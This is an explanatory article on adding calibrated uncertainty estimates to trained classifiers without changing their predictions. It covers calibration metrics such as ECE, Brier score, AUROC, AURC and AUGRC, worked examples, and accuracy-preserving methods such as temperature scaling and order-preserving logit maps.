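# Adding uncertainty estimates to a trained classifier without changing its accuracy

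## What a classifier's confidence means and what can be added after training

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might label a photograph with the animal it shows, a skin lesion with a diagnosis, or a forum post as "harmful" or "harmless". Most classifiers for images and text are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network reproduces the labels of many example inputs. Along with the class, a network outputs its confidence in that class, a number between 0 and 1. People act on this number. A hospital may let software settle the cases above 0.95 and send the rest to a doctor, and a moderation team may read only the posts with the lowest confidence.

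A classifier's confidence is often wrong, but it can be corrected without retraining the network. Some methods rescale the outputs, while others measure, inside the network, how far a new input lies from the training examples. Many users will accept either kind only if the predicted classes stay exactly the same, because those predictions have already been tested. If the predictions can't change, what information can distance add to the outputs?

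### From an input to a confidence

Suppose a network sorts photographs into cat, dog and horse. It receives each photograph as a grid of pixel values, and each layer turns its input into a new vector of numbers, called its activations. A photograph's vector in a hidden layer (any layer between input and output) is called an embedding. Researchers mostly use the embedding from the last hidden layer, which typically has hundreds or thousands of entries.

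From that embedding the output layer computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. Suppose they come out as 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. A function called softmax then turns them into positive numbers that sum to one, by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_k is the logit of class k and K is the number of classes. The exponentials of 2, 1 and 0 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, in this case cat, and its confidence is that probability, 0.665.

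Softmax discards the common level of the logits. For example, (12, 11, 10) gives the same three probabilities as (2, 1, 0), because adding 10 to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor. The output layer discards far more because it reduces a long embedding to three numbers, so two photographs with quite different embeddings can have identical logits. One embedding may lie among those of the training cats and the other far from those of all the training photographs, but the classifier outputs "cat, 0.665" for both. Distance between embeddings can add to the outputs only by using this discarded information.

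### What the number ought to mean

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols,

P(correct given confidence p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

The condition concerns groups of predictions. One can check whether about two thirds of the photographs with a confidence near 0.665 are classified correctly. A single photograph either shows a cat or does not, so one outcome cannot prove 0.665 right or wrong.

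This version, top-class calibration, concerns only the predicted class. Full calibration applies the same requirement to the whole probability vector. Among all inputs that receive (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), 66.5% should be cats, 24.5% dogs and 9% horses. If 66.5% are cats but the rest are split evenly between dogs and horses, the probabilities for dog and horse are wrong. The confidence is still right, so these inputs don't harm top-class calibration. Top-class calibration is enough for someone who only needs to know whether to trust the answer, but a doctor who also weighs the second most likely diagnosis needs the other probabilities to be right.

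A classifier can be overconfident on hard cases and underconfident on easy ones. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of correction methods, gives the example of a model that outputs 0.6 where the true frequency is 0.5, and 0.9 where it is 0.99.

### How well calibrated are classifiers before correction?

In theory, training with unlimited data should produce a perfectly calibrated model, because such a model minimizes the usual training losses. This isn't guaranteed with limited data and imperfect models. In 2017, Guo and colleagues measured the resulting miscalibration. They compared LeNet, an older five-layer design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Its expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence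 and accuracy, was 0.165, compared with 0.049 for LeNet. On most of their image and text datasets, the error was between 0.04 and 0.10.

Guo and colleagues also identified a likely mechanism. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, the probabilities on test images got worse while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Larger networks and weaker regularisation (the penalties that keep weights small) were associated with worse calibration, although the experiments did not establish cause.

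*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 models from 16 families and found that higher accuracy no longer meant worse calibration, contrary to what had been expected for a few years. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and a related design called MLP-Mixer were both accurate and well calibrated. Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated, but neither size nor the amount of training data explained the differences between families. The team suspected that architecture did.

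In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six networks on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt, the network they single out, classified 86.2% of the images correctly with a calibration error of 0.094. An older vision transformer classified 81.8% correctly with an error of 0.038. The more accurate network was again the worse calibrated one, but this time it was underconfident, meaning that it was right more often than its confidence implied. Two other recent designs, EVA and BEiT, were also underconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number, reduced ConvNeXt's error to 0.016. On four sets of medical images, however, convolutional networks, including ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than transformers.

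Language models used as classifiers are also overconfident. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, had six open language models decide whether to flag about 1,400 posts, prompts and replies as unsafe, and took each model's probability for its chosen option as its confidence. All six were overconfident, with calibration errors from 0.126 to 0.368. It seems that neither the size nor the sign of the error can be inferred from a classifier's age or accuracy, so it has to be measured on data like those the classifier will be used on. Some classifiers need little correction. In the comparison by Berta and colleagues, uncorrected older two-class models for tabular data did at least as well as about half of the correction methods, while uncorrected image classifiers with more than two classes did better than fewer than a fifth of them.

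### Why correct after training, and with what

Retraining would fix this directly, but often nobody can or wants to do it. Training may have been expensive. A hospital or regulator may have validated these exact weights, so any change would mean repeating the tests. Or the weights may be on a vendor's server, where the customer can't access them.

A post-hoc method leaves the weights fixed and works on the trained network's outputs. Fitting one requires a calibration set of labelled examples that were not used in training. Training examples are unsuitable because a network that has almost memorised them classifies them correctly far more often than new inputs. The calibration set can be modest, and Hekler and colleagues used a tenth of the ImageNet validation images. But it must resemble the inputs the network will later receive, and Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that training, calibration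 and test data share one distribution.

Output-only methods need only the classifier's probabilities, or its logits if these are available, and map them to better ones. Berta and colleagues fitted every method in their comparison to probabilities, since many models do not expose logits. This loses little, because the logarithms of the probabilities are the logits shifted by a constant. For example, the logarithms of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which are the logits (2, 1, 0) minus 2.41. Some vendors withhold even the probabilities. For OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, Hu could record only the verdict and a written confidence rating from 1 to 10, and had to leave the calibration error blank.

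Distance-based methods need much more access. *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (Tomani, Waseda and colleagues, 2023) introduced a typical one, Density-Aware Calibration. It takes a new input's embeddings from several hidden layers, measures how far each lies from its nearest neighbours among stored embeddings of training examples, and rescales the logits accordingly. The user therefore needs the calibration set, access to the network's hidden layers and the stored training embeddings. For ImageNet, storing embeddings for 1% of the training images was enough; for the smaller CIFAR datasets, the team stored them all. The method cannot be used through an interface that returns only probabilities. It is accuracy-preserving, meaning it leaves the predicted class of every input unchanged.

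### Three jobs that one score may not do equally well

People want several things from a confidence score and tend to confuse them. One is a correct probability, so that answers given a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Another is a useful ranking, with wrong answers scored lower than right ones, so that a reviewer who starts with the lowest scores finds the mistakes early. Researchers call this failure prediction. A third is a warning when an input comes from outside the training distribution, such as a photograph of a class absent from the training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, use a separate score and threshold for each of the last two tasks. The input must pass one threshold to count as familiar, and its predicted label must pass the other to count as trustworthy.

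A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for finding errors. If a classifier is right on 80% of its inputs, replacing every confidence with 0.8 makes its top-class calibration perfect. But every input then has the same score, so the score cannot be used to separate mistakes from correct answers.

Hu's moderators show a milder form of this in practice. OLMo-2-7B has a lower calibration error (0.127) than Gemma-2-9B (0.168). But when Hu left only the more confident half of the items to the software, the error rate on those items was 24.7% for OLMo, compared with 32.2% on all items, and 8.4% for Gemma, compared with 17.3%. OLMo makes more mistakes to begin with, which accounts for part of the difference. Still, keeping only the more confident half reduced OLMo's error rate by less than a quarter and Gemma's by about half. Temperature scaling cut the calibration errors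 of the six models by factors of 2.8 to 6.0, but it cannot help here because it doesn't change the order of the items, so the same ones would go to the reviewer.

A change in training can also make a classifier better at noticing unfamiliar inputs but worse at ranking its own errors. Li, Sha and colleagues trained the same network twice on CIFAR-100, once in the ordinary way and once with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix version was better at distinguishing images of handwritten digits from the classes it had learned, but worse at ranking its own errors on those classes.

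In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, photographs of food with four possible answers each. Under strong glare, when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the words in the right answer had the higher average probability in about 91% of pairs. When Ferdous severely darkened the photographs, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, close to guessing, but the average probability fell by only 0.057. The exact figures are imprecise because each condition had about 100 photographs, but sampling noise cannot explain such a large drop in accuracy.

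### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

Uncertainty about a label has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input. A blurred photograph may fit cat and dog equally well, people who label it will disagree, and more training data would not settle the matter. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having little or no training data similar to the input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) describes the difference in terms of distance, with ambiguous inputs lying close to several classes and unfamiliar ones lying far from the training data in general.

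Softmax probabilities describe only how the network divides probability among the classes it has, so they can miss the second source entirely. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) imagine a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane shares some feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may label it with high confidence. Measuring the airplane's distance from the training data helps only if the embedding captures how it differs from cats and dogs, and training does not push a network to learn features that its own classes do not require. When the team trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the embeddings of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats. A distance score separated the dogs from familiar inputs barely better than chance.

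## How uncertainty estimates are measured

Whether a score beats chance, or a correction improves calibration, depends on the metric. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counted 82 major metrics for calibration alone, with about ten new ones a year since 2017. Only a handful appear in most papers, but even these can rank the same two methods in opposite orders.

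### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of those (80%) are correct. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 26 of those (65%) are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Because the ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show the direction of each gap, so papers often add a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence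 for each bin. Here it would show overconfidence at 0.9 and underconfidence at 0.6.

The ECE depends on how the bins are chosen. A single bin from 0.5 to 1 would hold all 100 predictions, with an average confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.74. The ECE would then be 0.04, half the earlier value, because the underconfidence of one group would cancel part of the overconfidence of the other.

Very narrow bins, by contrast, can make a well-calibrated classifier look miscalibrated, because each bin holds few predictions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier makes a single prediction in a bin, with confidence 0.7. The bin's accuracy is either 0 or 1, so the gap between accuracy and confidence is either 0.7 or 0.3, and averages 0.42. With ten such predictions the average gap is still about 0.11, and with a hundred it is about 0.04. A small test set can cause the same problem. Lane describes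 one safeguard, which is to calculate how often a perfectly calibrated classifier would produce an ECE at least as large as the measured one by chance.

Several variants try to reduce these problems:

- Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions. With equal-width bins, a network that is nearly always confident leaves most bins almost empty.
- Kernel smoothing does away with bins. It estimates the accuracy at each confidence from all the predictions, giving more weight to those with a similar confidence.
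- Class-wise calibration error covers every class and not just the predicted one. For "dog", one collects all the photographs with a dog probability near 0.245, whatever the classifier predicted, and checks whether about 24.5% of them show dogs. This is stricter than top-class calibration but weaker than full calibration, since it never checks the whole probability vector at once.

Another variant, PIECE, also groups inputs by how close they lie to their neighbours, so that errors on common and unusual inputs cannot cancel.

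The choice of variant can change the result considerably. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) applied temperature scaling to a widely used vision transformer and tested it on 40,000 ImageNet photographs. The remaining error was 0.026 with either 15 equal-width bins or kernel smoothing, but 0.055 with adaptive bins. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues note that a binned ECE also favours correction methods that use binning, which replace each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. Smooth estimators may in turn favour smooth corrections. The paper therefore reports ECE only as a diagnostic and doesn't rank methods by it.

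### Brier score and log loss

A useless score can have an ECE of zero, and a better binning scheme would not fix this. The Brier score and the log loss avoid the problem because they compare the stated probabilities with the actual label of each input, without bins. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each class's probability and its true value, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The log loss is −log of the probability given to the true class. For the photograph with probabilities of 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for horse, the Brier score is 0.18 if it shows a cat and 1.02 if it shows a dog. The log loss is 0.41 for a cat and 1.41 for a dog.

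Both are proper scoring rules, which means that stating the true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss. A little algebra shows what else they measure. It is simplest for the top-class Brier score, which considers only whether the prediction was correct. If predictions with confidence p are correct with frequency q, their average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the calibration error, which becomes zero if the classifier outputs q instead of p. The second term is the refinement error, which is largest when q is 0.5 and zero when q is 0 or 1. Changing p does not affect it. The log loss splits into the same two parts, but with different formulas.

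One correction to the 100 predictions from before replaces confidences of 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.65, which recalibrates them perfectly. Another gives every prediction a confidence of 0.74, the overall accuracy.

| Confidence stated | ECE | Top-class Brier score | Calibration part | Refinement part | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.194 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.588 |
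| Recalibrated: 0.8 and 0.65 | 0 | 0.187 | 0 | 0.187 | 0.559 |
| Constant: 0.74 | 0 | 0.192 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.573 |

The two corrections are equally good by ECE. The constant has a worse Brier score because it no longer distinguishes predictions that are right 80% of the time from those that are right 65% of the time, which raises the refinement error by about 0.005. It still scores slightly better than the original, whose miscalibration added 0.007 to its Brier score. A lower Brier score therefore does not prove that a classifier is better at distinguishing its correct predictions from its incorrect ones, and it proves better calibration only if the refinement error is held fixed.

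Chidambaram and Ge tested the constant on their vision transformer. They measured the model's accuracy on 10,000 calibration photographs, used that number as the confidence for every test photograph, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other 999 classes. Accuracy stayed at 85.14%, and the ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, compared with 0.026 for temperature scaling. But the log loss rose from 0.65 to 1.45 and the Brier score from 0.227 to 0.275, whereas temperature scaling lowered both. The constant would therefore have looked like the best method in a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report little or nothing else, but don't dispute those papers' main findings.

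### Post-Hoc Improvement

Berta and colleagues compare corrections by their Post-Hoc Improvement, which is the original classifier's average loss minus its average loss after correction, both on the same test set. A positive value means the correction helped. In the worked example, perfect recalibration improves the Brier score by 0.007 and the constant improves it by 0.002. On Chidambaram and Ge's transformer, the same subtraction gives 0.008 for temperature scaling and −0.048 for the constant.

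Any proper scoring rule is suitable, but Berta's team prefers the Brier score for its ranking of several dozen methods because one confident mistake can make the log loss infinite. This happened in Chidambaram and Ge's experiment, where two older corrections, histogram binning and isotonic regression, gave some classes a probability of exactly zero. A common workaround is to clip the probabilities. *ShiftGuard* (2026), an evaluation of confidence and distance scores for image classifiers, sets a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, which limits the log loss from any single mistake to about 34.5. An average over a few thousand inputs can still depend heavily on a few such mistakes.

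Post-Hoc Improvement measures calibration only because a function of the outputs cannot lower the refinement error. The proof is short. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, show that the refinement error of a classifier f is the lowest loss that any function of its outputs can reach:

Refinement(f) = min over all g of Loss(g(f(x))).

The minimum is at the function that replaces each output with the class frequencies among inputs that receive that output. If a correction h is applied first, then for any function g, g(h(f(x))) is still a function of f(x), so the minimization already covered it. The refinement error therefore cannot be lower after h. It stays the same if h gives different results for different outputs, as temperature scaling does, and it can rise if h merges outputs, as the constant does. If the loss falls after such a correction, the calibration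 error must have fallen.

The proof depends on what h receives as input. A function of the confidence alone cannot separate two inputs with the same confidence, but a function of all the probabilities may be able to. For example, the probability vectors (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both give a confidence of 0.6, but predictions with one vector may be correct more often than predictions with the other. The full set of probabilities can therefore improve the confidence somewhat without any distance measurement, so a fair test of distance has to compare it with corrections that use the whole vector.

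A method that also uses embeddings does not depend on f(x) alone, so the limit does not apply to it. In the earlier example, 48 of the 60 predictions with confidence 0.9 were correct. Suppose that 40 of those 60 inputs have embeddings close to those of the training examples, and that 38 of these 40 predictions are correct, compared with 10 of the 20 for distant inputs. A correction that uses distance can assign confidence 0.95 to the close ones and 0.5 to the distant ones. With the remaining 40 predictions still at 0.65, the Brier score falls to 0.160, from the 0.187 that was the best possible using only the original confidence of 0.9 or 0.6. The predicted classes do not change, so 74 are still correct.

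The 0.027 that distance recovered here is part of the grouping loss, which is the part of the refinement error that arises because inputs with different chances of being correct receive the same output. The rest of the refinement error is irreducible and would remain even for the best possible classifier. *Beyond calibration* (2022) gives examples of accurate, calibrated classifiers that still have a large grouping loss. Whether distance can recover any of that loss has to be tested. If the distant predictions in the example had also been right 80% of the time, knowing the distance would not have helped.

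A positive Post-Hoc Improvement from a method that uses embeddings may come from better calibration, lower refinement error or both. To separate them, one can fit a good output-only correction to the same classifier and measure how much further the distance-based method lowers the loss. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues estimate refinement error by the loss that remains after temperature scaling. Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it may leave some miscalibration, which this estimate would include in the refinement error. If a distance-based method is compared only with temperature scaling, a more flexible output-only correction might have achieved some of the same gains.

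### Metrics for ranking errors

Calibration and refinement both concern probabilities, but a reviewer who reads the least confident predictions first needs only a good order. Any score can supply an order, even if it isn't a probability, such as a distance. Suppose two scores rank the same ten predictions, seven right and three wrong, from most to least trusted. Score A puts the errors in places 5, 7 and 8, and score B puts them in places 1, 9 and 10.

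AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Here, seven correct and three wrong predictions form 21 pairs. Under score A, the three wrong predictions have four, five and five correct ones above them, so the AUROC is 14/21, or 0.67. Under score B, the counts are zero, seven and seven, which also gives 0.67. A random order gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect order gives 1.

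The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, often written FPR95, is the share of wrong predictions accepted when the threshold is just low enough to accept at least 95% of the correct ones. With seven correct predictions, that means accepting all seven. Score A ranks the last of them 10th, below all three errors, so its FPR95 is 100%. Score B ranks the last one 8th, below one error, so its FPR95 is 33%. Some papers instead treat errors as the positive class and report the share of correct predictions that must be flagged to catch 95% of the errors. This gives 43% for A and 100% for B, which reverses their order. AUROC is the same under either convention.

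The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage across all thresholds. Coverage is the share of inputs the classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. At 40% coverage, the four predictions accepted using score A are all correct, so its selective risk is zero, compared with 25% for score B. At 80% coverage, the risk is 37.5% for A and 12.5% for B. Which score is better depends on how many unanswered inputs the reviewer can take.

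AURC is the area under this curve, and lower is better. In practice it is the average of the selective risks after the first prediction, the first two, and so on up to all ten. It is 0.166 for A and 0.324 for B. No order could bring it to zero, because the classifier must accept all three errors at full coverage. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) state the limit in terms of accuracy in *One Score, Two Decisions*. If a classifier is right on a share p of inputs and answers a share c, its selective accuracy cannot exceed p/c (or 1, if that is smaller). They asked eight small language models to diagnose patients with very rare diseases. The best was right 4.6% of the time, so even if a perfect score selected the most reliable tenth of its answers, at most 46% of those could be correct.

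E-AURC, or excess AURC, is a score's AURC minus the AURC of a perfect order, which is 0.065 in this example. The E-AURC is 0.101 for A and 0.259 for B. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) examines the same shortfall separately at each coverage, which shows where on the curve a score loses accuracy.

| | Score A | Score B | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
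| Places of the three errors | 5, 7, 8 | 1, 9, 10 | 8, 9, 10 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| FPR95, accepting correct predictions | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| AURC | 0.166 | 0.324 | 0.065 |
| E-AURC | 0.101 | 0.259 | 0 |
| AUGRC | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.045 |

Real test sets are much larger, so the numbers vary less. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, used the ordinary softmax confidence of a 110-layer ResNet to rank its errors. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the AUROC was 0.908, the FPR95 was 45% and the AURC was 0.010. On CIFAR-100, they were 0.850, 66% and 0.094. The AURC was over nine times higher on CIFAR-100, although the AUROC was only modestly lower. Much of that increase comes from the larger number of mistakes on CIFAR-100, so raw AURC values are not comparable between classifiers with different accuracy.

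### The dispute over AURC

AURC gives the most weight to errors near the top of the confidence ranking, because the top-ranked prediction is in every accepted set and is the only one in the smallest set. Among ten predictions, an error in first place adds 0.293 to AURC and an error in last place adds 0.010. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) derives the general rule that an error ranked above a share G of all predictions has weight −ln(1 − G). The average weight is 1. The weight is 0.69 at the median and 4.6 at the 99th percentile, and it grows without limit towards the top.

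Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this makes AURC unfit for comparing methods. Ordering the ten predictions at random gives an average AURC of 0.3, the overall error rate. Score B has a worse AURC of 0.324, although it ranks the correct prediction above the wrong one in two thirds of pairs. Traub's team found a real example on CIFAR-10, where one method had higher accuracy and better ranking quality than another but a worse AURC. Four of that method's 446 errors produced the first four peaks in its risk-coverage curve, up to a coverage of about 27%. Many of the two methods' most confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabelled photographs, so AURC may have penalised the methods for mistakes in the labels.

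E-AURC does not fix this, since subtracting the perfect order's AURC leaves the weights as they were. According to Traub and colleagues, it also still depends on the classifier's accuracy, which it was supposed to remove. They propose a different area, AUGRC. At each threshold it counts accepted errors as a share of all inputs, and not as a share of the accepted ones. The weight of an error then rises in a straight line with its rank, and the area works out as

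AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²,

where acc is the accuracy and AUROC refers to ranking errors. For scores A and B, this is 0.115. Averaged over all thresholds, 11.5% of the inputs end up as errors that nobody reviews. The change matters in practice. When Traub's team ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, the top three differed between AURC and AUGRC on five of them.

In the formula, AUGRC falls linearly as AUROC rises when acc is fixed, so the two metrics always rank accuracy-preserving methods in the same order. The choice for these methods is therefore between AUROC and AURC. AUGRC was designed to combine accuracy and ranking in one number, which is useful when methods change the predictions.

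Researchers have not settled that choice. Zhou and colleagues describe Traub's objection but keep AURC, treating it as a weighted error rate that one can estimate and train on. They show that the usual estimate is biased on small samples but converges to the true value as the sample grows. Rabanser and Papernot cite evidence that a higher AUROC does not guarantee a larger area under the accuracy-coverage curve, so selecting methods by AUROC can lower accuracy on the answers the classifier gives. At fixed accuracy, this criticism applies equally to AUGRC. In late 2026, *ShiftGuard* still reports AURC alongside AUROC.

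For a general comparison of accuracy-preserving methods, AUROC together with the selective risk at a few realistic coverages seems safer than AURC. AURC averages over many coverages that no one intends to use, and it gives the most weight to the lowest ones, where the estimates rest on the fewest predictions and are therefore the noisiest. This weighting makes sense for a hospital that plans to automate only the most confident tenth of its cases, because errors among those cases are the worst kind, and score B would be a poor choice there. But the hospital already knows its coverage, so it can look at the selective risk at that coverage instead. *ShiftGuard* lists this risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

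None of these metrics accounts for how harmful an error is. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have identical risk-coverage curves even if the confident errors are serious in one system and minor in the other, and that AURC can rank the system with the lower overall utility higher. The same holds for any metric that uses only the order of right and wrong answers, including AUROC. A skin classifier that confidently calls a melanoma harmless can therefore score the same as one that confidently confuses two harmless moles. Replacing the error count in AUGRC with a weighted loss can account for this difference, but AUGRC can then no longer be calculated from AUROC and accuracy alone.

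### Which metric for which job

Post-Hoc Improvement in Brier score or log loss shows whether a correction gives better probabilities. ECE and a reliability diagram can then show the size and direction of the remaining miscalibration. For failure prediction, the relevant metrics are AUROC between right and wrong predictions and selective risk at the planned coverage. For the 100 predictions at the start, AUROC is 0.59 both before and after perfect recalibration. The constant has an AUROC of 0.5, and the imagined correction that uses distance has an AUROC of 0.75.

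*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) observes that papers on calibration usually report ECE without a risk-coverage analysis, while papers on abstention report AURC without checking whether the confidences match the observed accuracy. Its dataset has only 917 images, so it also reports AURC for each data split, because a pooled value could hide how much the estimate varies.

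Out-of-distribution detection uses AUROC and FPR95 as well, but the two groups are familiar and unfamiliar inputs. FPR95 is then the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. An AUROC of 0.9 can therefore mean two different things, so a paper has to state which groups it compares. The result also depends on which unfamiliar inputs the researchers chose, since some are much harder to detect, such as dogs for a network trained to recognize cats.

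A deployed classifier makes mistakes on familiar inputs and also receives unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues therefore extend AURC to test sets that contain both, keeping their separate thresholds for familiarity and for the label. Their metric, DS-AURC, uses the best pair of thresholds at each coverage. Because one threshold can be left fixed so that only a single score is used, DS-AURC can never be worse than the ordinary AURC. A lower value after adding a distance score is therefore partly a result of how the metric is defined, and it shows only what the two scores could achieve if someone chose the thresholds using the test labels.

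## When a correction leaves the predicted class unchanged

Whether a correction is accuracy-preserving usually follows from its formula, so nobody needs test data to find out. Zhao, Zhan and Shen (2026), in *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*, state the condition for a correction φ that turns logits z into new logits:

argmax_c φ(z)_c = argmax_c z_c, for every z.

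The notation argmax_c means the class c with the largest score. The condition must hold for every z, because a correction that leaves the predicted class unchanged for all 10,000 test inputs may still change it for another input. Softmax gives larger logits larger probabilities, so the class with the largest corrected logit also has the largest corrected probability.

### Dividing by a temperature

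Suppose a correction divides all logits of an input by a positive number T, called the temperature. If z_a > z_b for two of these logits, then z_a/T > z_b/T. The largest logit therefore stays the largest, and the predicted class doesn't change.

The proof requires T to be the same for all classes of one input, but T can differ between inputs. It can depend on the logits, the embedding, or the embedding's distance to the training examples. Density-Aware Calibration uses distance this way, so it doesn't change any predicted class. The only other requirement is that T be positive, because a negative T would reverse the order of the classes.

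For the photograph with logits (2, 1, 0), a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities from (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to (0.506, 0.307, 0.186), and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to (0.867, 0.117, 0.016). Very high temperatures bring the confidence close to 1/3, and very low ones bring it close to 1. Any confidence in between can be reached by choosing the temperature, but that choice also determines the probabilities of dog and horse. A temperature that lowers the probability of cat always raises that of horse, the least likely class.

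### Applying one increasing function to every logit

The same argument works for any strictly increasing function f. If z_a > z_b, then f(z_a) > f(z_b). For example, suppose f leaves logits up to 1 unchanged and halves the part of any logit above 1. It turns (2, 1, 0) into (1.5, 1, 0), which lowers the confidence to 0.547, but the predicted class is still cat. The function must be strictly increasing because a flat stretch would give different logits the same value and create ties.

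However, such a function can respond to the overall level of the logits, which softmax ignores. It turns (12, 11, 10) into (6.5, 6, 5.5), which gives a confidence of 0.506, while (2, 1, 0) gives 0.547. Replacing the logits with the logarithms of the probabilities before applying f removes this dependence. Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, studied the same problem in matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds an offset for each class. They reduced the log loss on street scenes from 0.404 to 0.328 by restricting the matrix so that adding the same constant to every logit had no effect.

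A learned function needs a guarantee that it increases. Zhao and colleagues use a small neural network for f and don't force it to be increasing. Instead, they train a second network to recover each logit from f's output and add a penalty for recovery errors. This encourages f never to take the same value twice, and a continuous function with that property must increase or decrease everywhere. A decreasing f would fit the labels badly, so training avoids it. On CIFAR-10, the error rate rose from 4.52% to 4.69% without the penalty and stayed at 4.52% with it.

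The penalty covers only 100 reference points and tolerates small errors, so it doesn't guarantee that the predicted class stays the same, as the paper acknowledges. An unchanged error rate doesn't prove that every prediction stayed the same. The paper suggests checking the class after correction in safety-critical uses. This is easy because the original logits are still available, and the software can revert to them whenever the two classes differ.

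### Order-preserving maps

Temperatures and shared increasing functions both keep the order of all the classes. Rahimi, Shaban and colleagues (2020), in *Intra Order-Preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks*, describe every continuous correction of the logits that does so. One can build such a correction in four steps:

1. Sort the logits from largest to smallest.
2. Choose a new gap between each pair of neighbours, positive if the old logits differed and zero if they were tied.
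3. Choose any value for the smallest logit and add up the gaps from there.
4. Put the results back in the original order of the classes.

The logits (2, 1, 0) have gaps of 1 and 1. Changing the gaps to 0.3 and 2 gives (2.3, 2, 0), with probabilities of 0.543, 0.402 and 0.054. This lowers the probabilities of both cat and horse, which changing the temperature cannot do. In the paper, a small neural network computes the gaps from all the logits. The gaps could also depend on distance from the training data without changing the order, since the proof only requires them to be positive.

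Rahimi and colleagues also show that a continuous order-preserving map that treats each logit separately must apply the same increasing function to every class. Tied logits must stay tied, so if cat and dog both have logit t, then f_cat(t) must equal f_dog(t), and t can be any number.

Keeping the order of the classes is a stronger requirement than keeping the predicted class. A correction that turns (2, 1, 0) into (2, 0, 1) still predicts cat but swaps the other two classes. *Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation* (2025) uses "accuracy-preserving" as a synonym for order-preserving, but this swap preserves accuracy without preserving the order. The difference matters to a doctor who reads the two most likely diagnoses. A correction has to preserve the whole order to keep the k most likely classes the same for every k.

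### Attaching a separate score

The simplest way to keep the predicted class unchanged is to leave the logits as they are and report a second number beside the prediction, so that a mistake in computing that number cannot change the class. The number could be the distance to the nearest training examples or an estimate of the chance that the prediction is correct.

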